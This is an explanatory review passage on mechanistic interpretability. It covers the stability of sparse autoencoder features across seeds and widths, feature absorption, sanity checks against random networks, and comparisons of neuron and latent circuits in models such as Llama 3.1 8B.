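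For example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) is 2 times the dictionary vector (0.6, 0.8). Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1.6, 1.2) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neuron readings change, but the coefficient is still 2.

This argument covers only the ideal solution and only rotations. A real training run may depend slightly on the axes, because Adam does. Some layers also allow other changes of basis. For example, making a ReLU neuron's activations ten times larger need not affect the network's output, but the same relative error in reconstructing that neuron then adds 100 times as much to the SAE's loss. So a dictionary fitted to MLP activations depends on scales that the architecture leaves arbitrary.

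Learned directions also depend on the sparsity penalty, the dictionary's width and its random starting weights, none of which are properties of the network under study.

### One encoding step or a sparse solver

An SAE applies one matrix and one nonlinearity to every activation instead of searching for the best sparse coefficients. This is faster but less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

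The small SAE above has such a gap. For the activation (1, 0), the correct nonnegative coefficients are (0.58, 0, 1.15). The readings are 0, −0.87 and 0.87, so the encoder outputs (0, 0, 0.87). The decoder turns this into (0.75, −0.43), which is 0.5 away from the original activation.

No other encoder weights would be right for every input. The correct first coefficient is 1 at f_1, −f_2 and −f_3, because −f_2 = f_1 + f_3 and −f_3 = f_1 + f_2. ReLU outputs 1 only when its input is 1, so the affine function inside it would have to equal 1 at all three points. These points are not on one line, so the function would equal 1 everywhere in the plane, including at f_2, where the correct coefficient is 0.

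Nelson and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic activations built from 4,096 random vectors in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. They trained pairs of SAEs, matched their latents, and divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. With the ordinary encoder, this overlap was 0.49. It rose to 0.91 when they kept the dictionaries but computed the coefficients by orthogonal matching pursuit. An encoder that refined its coefficients over five steps raised the overlap to 0.997 and cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001.

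On activations from Pythia-160M, SAEs trained with the better methods agreed less with each other. The overlap was 0.53 with the one-step encoder, 0.47 with matching pursuit and 0.38 with the five-step encoder, although the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute its low overlap to the difficulty of training it. A weak encoder might also push two SAEs towards the same crude solution, in which case their agreement would be little evidence of accuracy.

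Two fits with identical dictionaries can still assign different coefficients to the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every latent has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. A stability test should therefore compare the coefficients as well as the dictionary vectors.

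### Changing the random seed

The simplest stability test is to train the same SAE twice from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the data and their order fixed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows angles of up to 46 degrees, but it is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

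Two SAEs trained on an MLP output in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs in the Pythia experiment, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Agreement between SAEs fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

Latents that appear in only one of the two SAEs can still be interpretable. One was described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else.

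Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran the test on a much larger scale, with 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. They counted how many of the other 95 contained a dictionary vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given one. The average was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because these SAEs were half as wide and only the decoders had to match. A latent counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. At similar sparsity, the results depended heavily on the type of SAE:

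| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ¹ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. The older ReLU design is the most stable by a wide margin but reconstructs the activations worst. More training data doesn't make TopK fully stable, as about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

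The unstable latents matter less to the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for the difference in frequency by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

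The unstable latents of different SAEs also occupy much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because each run divided the plane differently. But in GPT-2 the shared region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so knowing that the region is reproducible doesn't help much with interpreting it.

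A seed test can also overstate agreement if the SAEs share their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had shared starting weights. Other researchers had matched latents between layers using that collection. McCann found that SAEs trained on different Pythia models had closely matching dictionary vectors, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, even though neither SAE could reconstruct the other model's activations without a rotation. Shared starting weights might also explain that close match. Running each SAE on the other model's activations is a useful second check.

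### Changing the width

If SAEs found the network's true features, a large enough one should find them all, and a larger one should find no more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and no unit in it can be split into simpler ones.

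Latents from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one to test whether the smaller SAE missed anything. A latent was novel if it improved the reconstruction; if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now included twice. Latents with a cosine below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to be novel. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the error of the SAE containing it rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

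So small SAEs are incomplete, but large ones combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular unit vectors, a blue square at full strength has coefficients of 1 and 1, for an ℓ¹ norm of 2. A single unit-length latent halfway between them needs a coefficient of only 1.41. The ℓ¹ penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent in a wide SAE, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

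Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 dictionary vectors. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a vector's parts, a language model picked the right vector out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

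The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so the decomposition is far from exact. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein out of these parts. But the parts closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the activations. This makes it hard to say which width has the right units, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

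### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one broad latent is replaced by several narrow ones as an SAE gets wider. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent represents tokens starting with a capital L and another represents those starting with a lowercase l. The paper detects splits by training a classifier on a few latents at a time. If adding one more latent clearly improves the classification of words starting with L, the feature is probably split. Splitting does little harm, since someone who finds both latents can combine them.

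Absorption is worse because it is hard to notice. In another of these SAEs, one latent seemed to detect tokens starting with S, and did so fairly well. But it did not activate on the token "short", where a latent for that particular word activated instead. The "short" latent's cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

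Absorption can lower the sparsity penalty. Let f_0 be "starts with S" and f_1 be "short", with perpendicular unit directions. The word "short" always has both features, so its activation is f_0 + f_1. Using one latent for each feature gives an ℓ¹ penalty of 2. If the second latent points along f_0 + f_1 instead, it can represent the word alone with a coefficient of 1.41, provided the first latent is inactive. The reconstruction stays exact because f_1 never occurs without f_0. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

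In this case the misleading dictionary has a lower loss, so every seed may well find it. A perfectly stable dictionary can still have latents that fail to activate on some inputs containing their feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in wider and sparser SAEs. An interpreter can look for absorption by training a linear classifier for the feature on the raw activations, then examining the inputs that the classifier gets right but on which the latent does not activate.

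### Random networks and random dictionaries

A good test of a dictionary should fail on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which tokens activated that latent.

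The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too. A random network still turns the same word into related vectors, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which are easy to describe. The scores fell to about chance only when each token received a new random embedding at each occurrence, which destroyed any link between the activations and the words.

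In trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks most still responded to only one or a few. Seed stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version the dictionary vectors kept their random starting values throughout training, and in another they could move by at most about 37 degrees. These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few latents. They were marginally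 better at editing facts, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 features, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types of SAE only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

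This is a hard test. The approximate formula for random dictionaries implies that ℓ¹ minimisation would start to fail at about 14 active vectors, even with the true dictionary. Still, TopK's success shows that SAEs can sometimes solve it. Methods can also rank differently on stability and accuracy, since TopK had more unstable latents than JumpReLU on GPT-2 but recovered far more of the true features here.

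### Remedies

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

Σ_i ‖h − ĥ_i‖²

where ĥ_i uses only the first m_i latents. Their main version used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, the smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent. Silencing "starts with S" on that word would then increase the error. The incentive to absorb remains if both latents are in the same group.

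With 40 active latents on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter instead of three, but it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train. The improvement is large, but first letters are a narrow test, and the nested SAEs were among those that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

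Other remedies are meant to make dictionaries more stable between runs. Archetypal SAEs, developed by Fel and colleagues, require every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of actual activations, so no vector can point to a part of the space the data never reach. According to Nelson and colleagues, this makes the dictionaries of different runs more alike. Nelson and colleagues' own penalty, which pushes apart vectors that are active together, raised the overlap between runs from 0.52 to 0.59 on a vision model but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.53 on Pythia-160M.

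Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries of several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible vectors to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several SAEs to get one. It also favours whatever all the runs have in common, so it wouldn't remove an error that occurs in all of them, such as absorption.

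### Whether the true features can be recovered

Some recent theorems guarantee that an SAE finds the true features, but only under strong conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues for extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive inner products. Ivanov and colleagues' triangle and pair would meet this condition on directions, but the pentagon would not, because its neighbouring directions have positive inner products. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet it, so a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates could hold at most 8,192 such features, far fewer than the number of latents in many SAEs. Tang and colleagues show that only the true features minimise an approximate version of the loss, which is valid when activity is sparse enough.

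Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, fit such results into a more optimistic account with three steps. First, they argue that classifiers represent features up to a linear map. Second, sparse coding undoes that map, under the conditions given by compressed sensing theory. Third, since nobody has a list of the true features, tests based on human behaviour measure whether the recovered ones make sense to people.

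An earlier version of the paper by Klindt and colleagues gives some evidence for the first step. They showed a vision network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The activations for the first two added up to roughly those for the third. This effect was statistically significant across ten such examples in the activations, but not in the raw pixels. For the third step, they cite studies in which people had to pick out the one word that didn't belong in a group whose other words shared a dimension. In one of these, by Murphy and colleagues, precision was 46% with ordinary word vectors and 92% with sparse, nonnegative ones.

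The stability tests mostly bear on the second step. Compressed sensing assumes a suitable dictionary and a proper solver, while an SAE has to learn the dictionary and uses a one-step encoder. Its failures are compatible with the account, so better sparse coding might still recover the features. Absorption is harder to explain this way, because the sparsest description isn't the one we want. On the third step, Heap and colleagues showed that latents can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned, although they used language models rather than people as judges.

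### Using an unstable dictionary

A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Nelson and colleagues' benchmarks partly support this view. On Pythia-160M, the latents of standard TopK SAEs overlapped less between runs than those of SAEs that allow negative coefficients (0.40 against 0.63). Yet the TopK SAEs were slightly better at detecting known concepts and clearly better at removing misleading correlations from a classifier. Such scores are weak evidence that a dictionary is useful, however, if partly random dictionaries score nearly as well.

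A stronger defence is that we can check a single latent without trusting the rest of the dictionary. If one run produces a latent that seems to detect French text, we can measure how often it is right on new text and see what happens to the model's output when we change the latent. These tests work whether or not a run with another seed would produce the same latent.

Claims about what a model lacks are much riskier. If a search of one SAE finds no latent for deception, a different seed or width might have produced one, or more specific latents might have absorbed it. A monitor that relies on a single latent could likewise miss cases where a narrower latent activates instead. For a known concept with labelled examples, a linear classifier trained on the raw activations is safer, and in Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test, no SAE's latents did as well as this kind of classifier.

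## Comparing neurons and learned directions in causal experiments

A neuron or a latent can have a clear description and still have no effect on the network's output. To check, researchers change the unit's activation while the network runs and see whether the output changes. They can also use these experiments to compare neurons and SAE latents directly, by counting how many units of each kind it takes to account for a behaviour.

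### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or latents, and its edges are the influences of one node on another. Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two tokens as two nodes, because the neuron may matter at only one of them.

Suppose the behaviour is verb agreement, so that after "The parents" the model should score "are" higher than "is". The score a language model gives each possible next token is called a logit, and we can measure the behaviour by subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". To test a circuit, we run the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. This removes the information each unit's activation carries about the particular sentence, but keeps the activation at a typical level so that later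 layers still receive fairly normal input.

Two scores then place the circuit between the intact model and a model with every unit ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

completeness = (all but the circuit − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

Each term is the average logit difference over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should survive without the circuit. For example, if the logit difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with the circuit alone and 1.4 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. We need completeness because a network may have a backup mechanism. A circuit that omits the backup can be perfectly faithful, but its completeness will be well above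 0 because the rest of the model still performs well without the circuit.

Neither score detects units that cancel. Suppose three units add 4, 3 and −3 to the logit difference and nothing else affects it. A circuit with only the first unit has a faithfulness of 1. Removing that unit leaves 3 − 3 = 0, so the circuit's completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect even though the circuit omits two units with large effects. The harder a method searches for small circuits with good scores, the more likely it is to return one that omits units that cancel.

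### Choosing units by attribution

There are too many sets of units to test them all, so researchers rank the units by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the behaviour, and keep the top k. The simplest estimate takes the change in a unit's activation between the original sentence and a counterfactual one, such as "The parent", and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation.

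This estimate fails when the gradient changes as the activation changes. If a unit's activation v rises from 0 to 2 and the logit difference is ReLU(v − 1), the true effect is 1. But the gradient at v = 2 is 1, so the estimate is 2. Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. In practice, the method approximates this average with a limited number of steps (Arora and colleagues used ten). Each step needs its own backward pass, and the result can be noisy in deep models.

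A newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the current input. For example, SiLU turns 2 into 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88 and attributes exactly 1.76 to the input. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient would give 2.18. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the scaling in RMSNorm. Gated neurons multiply two values computed from the same vector, so the gradient method counts their product twice, and RelP halves the gradient to correct for this. These approximations affect only the ranking, and the researchers still score the chosen circuit on the original model.

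### What a fair comparison needs

To compare neurons with latents fairly, we have to take both from the same place in the network, rank them by the same method and allow the same number of each. Otherwise one circuit may be smaller only because its attribution method was better or its site more convenient.

Counting units is complicated because an SAE doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. The usual set-up treats the entire reconstruction error as a single node, which can be included in the circuit if its attribution is high enough. This favors the SAE, because in Llama 3.1 8B that one node contains 4,096 uninterpreted numbers.

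Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for learned directions in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their circuits of SAE latents were smaller than circuits of neurons for the same behaviour. They also used the latents in a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents a classifier depends on and ablates those irrelevant to the task, which makes the classifier generalise better. SHIFT only works if the person can tell what each unit represents, and Marks and colleagues considered neurons too polysemantic for that.

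Arora and colleagues object that earlier comparisons took their "neurons" from the MLP output, which has no privileged basis, instead of from the MLP activations, which have one.

### Agreement circuits in Llama

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using Marks and colleagues' benchmark and much of their code. The benchmark has four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence so far | Correct verb | What makes it harder |
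|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | Nothing |
| The athlete that the managers | like | An earlier noun with a different number |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | A whole clause between subject and verb |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | Another noun between subject and verb |

For each kind, they ranked units using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and scored the circuits on 40 other pairs. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many latents as the vectors had coordinates.

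With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores. Using activations instead of outputs removed most of the SAEs' advantage, and switching to RelP removed the rest. With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of those available at even a single token, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved the results for MLP-output SAEs and did not improve those for residual-stream SAEs, so part of the original gap came from the attribution method.

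Frames help explain the 100-fold difference. The MLP output is the sum of the neurons' output columns, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. Llama therefore has a built-in dictionary of 14,336 vectors for a space of 4,096 dimensions, a redundancy of 3.5, and the network itself computes the coefficients. Reading the MLP output coordinate by coordinate discards this dictionary, while an SAE has to learn a new one. The comparison between neurons and the MLP-output SAE is fair because both decompose the same vector, even though the neurons sit before the output matrix and the SAE's units sit after it.

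The result held in several variations. Neurons still did well when the ranking used only the original sentences, without counterfactuals, and when ablation set activations to zero instead of their mean. Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters gave similar results, and making the SAEs wider hardly changed the size of their circuits.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues inspected a 500-node circuit for the sentences about secretaries and cars, and much of it made sense. Neurons in the middle layers indicated whether the subject was plural, and neurons in the last few layers indicated which verb form should follow. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. But one of the most important neurons, in layer 30, had positive activations for the English word "it" and negative ones for various Russian nouns and pronouns. The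 connections are even harder to follow, since starting from 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Verb agreement is an easy test because it depends on one yes-or-no property of the subject. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had earlier traced these steps in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, learned dictionaries that imitate the computation of MLP blocks.

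For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the state group never changed the top answer.

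A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had an effect across the whole set of 50 questions. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that one neuron can control one step of a computation.

The Dallas circuit as a whole is weaker evidence, because people selected its neurons by their descriptions. The other 234 neurons also had high attribution, but the six-group account leaves their role unexplained. The researchers also chose a separate multiplier for each group, which gave each group several chances to produce the expected effect.

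Their study of addition is less open to this objection because the researchers searched for neurons using a numerical criterion. The model added every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they scored how well each neuron's attribution separated the sums ending in that digit from all the others, where 0.5 means chance and 0 or 1 means perfect separation. At least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1 for every digit. As a check, they also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. Remainders after division by 3 or 7 are of little use for adding in base 10, and the scores for these stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

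The addition neurons also show that automatic descriptions can be misleading. A neuron in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, but its description was about the word "and" before lists, so anyone searching the descriptions for arithmetic would have missed it.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons and for better descriptions, and note that their code uses computing hardware inefficiently. They have since built an automated pipeline that they say largely addresses these problems.

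### Groups of neurons

One way to group neurons is to look for sets that are often active together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, arrange a layer's MLP activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it by a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with a weight for each member, and Y lists how strongly each group is present at each token. The entries of Z can be negative because MLP activations take both signs, but the entries of Y can't, so groups can only be added together, not subtracted. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. The fitting procedure also sets all but the largest weights in each group to zero.

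The groups are learned directions, but each consists of a limited number of neurons, so we can see which parts of the network produce it. For example, the groups for the days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day has a few more of its own. Multiplying a group's direction by the output matrix gives its effect on the residual stream.

To test the groups, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. They measured how similar each sentence's activations were to the group's direction, averaged the results for each set of sentences, and took the logarithm of the ratio between the fitting and neutral averages. If the average similarity is 0.4 for fitting sentences and 0.2 for neutral ones, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. More than three quarters of the groups had positive scores, a result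 about as good as that of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. SAEs with the same number of latents, trained on the same data, did worse.

They also amplified each direction while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and had a language model grade the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The groups scored higher than the public SAEs, and higher than directions calculated from labelled examples by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Only the best of 14 combinations of strength and sign counted for each direction, so the scores reflect how well a direction works when well tuned.

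The experiments used only 100 to 400 groups per layer. The researcher has to choose that number, as with the width of an SAE, and a different choice might yield different groups. But the results suggest that some apparent polysemanticity in single neurons comes from interpreting each neuron apart from the rest of its group.

*DUNE* (2026) splits units instead of combining them. It clusters the texts that activate a unit and divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits that add up to the original. In language models, though, it splits coordinates of the MLP output rather than neurons.

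### Training networks with few connections

We can also train a network so that its neurons are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, which discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates.

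Weight sparsity privileges the axes of the residual stream as well as the neurons. We can rotate the stream of an ordinary transformer and adjust the weights to match, but in a weight-sparse transformer the rotation would turn a row with three nonzero weights into a row with hundreds or thousands, which would violate the sparsity constraint.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well. For 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while mean ablation disabled everything else. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges. In one task, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, and its key parts are two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and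 the other distinguishes double marks from single ones. The attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model, with nothing ablated, made this mistake. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the prediction was tested on the complete model, with inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

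The main drawback is that a model of a given size predicts worse as more of its weights are set to zero, though its circuits get smaller. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also tried training a sparse model to help explain an ordinary one, by training it alongside the ordinary model with learned maps between their activations. The results are preliminary, and because the maps are a kind of sparse autoencoder, they bring back reconstruction error.

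Later evidence suggests that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. A researcher who replicated the main results also pruned a model for a nonsense task: following male names with "is" and female names with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed meaning. One had negative activations for female names in the pruned circuit and positive activations for male names in the full model.

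The same researcher pruned a model 100 times for a task with two names of opposite sex, then tested the resulting circuits on sentences where both names had the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun in 81% of these sentences, but many of the circuits almost always gave the wrong one. Those circuits had apparently been giving the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second name's, instead of the pronoun that matched the first name.

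These pruned circuits result partly from zero ablation, which the replication used because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The criticism also applies to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Attribution is probably less vulnerable, because it ranks units one at a time instead of searching for the combination with the best score. Still, Arora and colleagues also rely on ablating almost the whole network, so cancellation could make their circuits look more complete than they are. One could check by ablating random subsets of the units outside a circuit. If those units don't matter, the output should stay about the same whichever of them we remove.

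### Whether to start with neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that interpreters should learn all they can from neurons before turning to learned dictionaries. Neurons leave no reconstruction error and need no extra training, so we can read them at any point in a model's development. Dictionaries add problems such as feature splitting and absorption. At the very least, researchers who propose a new dictionary method should compare it with MLP neurons.

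The usual reply is that many neurons remain polysemantic even when they perform well in circuits. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory project, found that typical neurons in Gemma 2 2B were active on 10% to 25% of tokens, in patterns that mostly looked random. Neurons with high attribution were easier to interpret, and their peaks stood out about twice as clearly. But attribution requires a behaviour to explain, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't use it to narrow down half a million neurons. A list of labelled latents is more convenient to search.

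Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that interpreters have focused too much on what activates a neuron and too little on what it adds to the residual stream. One Llama neuron is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. On this view, a neuron can be polysemantic over a whole dataset and still have a clear role on each input. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

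Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes much further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who had helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, went back to InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. The essay makes a similar claim about most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

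As part of this argument, Cammarata now believes that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Elhage and colleagues had conceded that something like this was possible. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

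Cammarata's result for InceptionV1 is striking, but ease of interpretation is a weak test without a baseline. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the images that most activate a random direction can also look alike. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), includes random directions as a baseline. It groups the circuits around each neuron into "modes" and concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Some neurons have several modes, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, so some polysemanticity remains to be explained.

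My reading of "clean" matters less here than what the two sides would predict.

If each neuron represents a single concept, a description of a neuron written from one set of texts should predict when the neuron is active on new texts and what happens when we ablate it. These predictions should be much more accurate than those made the same way for a random direction. If superposition is common, descriptions of many neurons should fail this test, while descriptions of learned directions should pass.

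### What laboratories use in late 2026

Interpretability tools still rarely use neurons as their unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap note that most current tools use learned dictionaries, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. In May 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of networks, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, a tool of the third kind.

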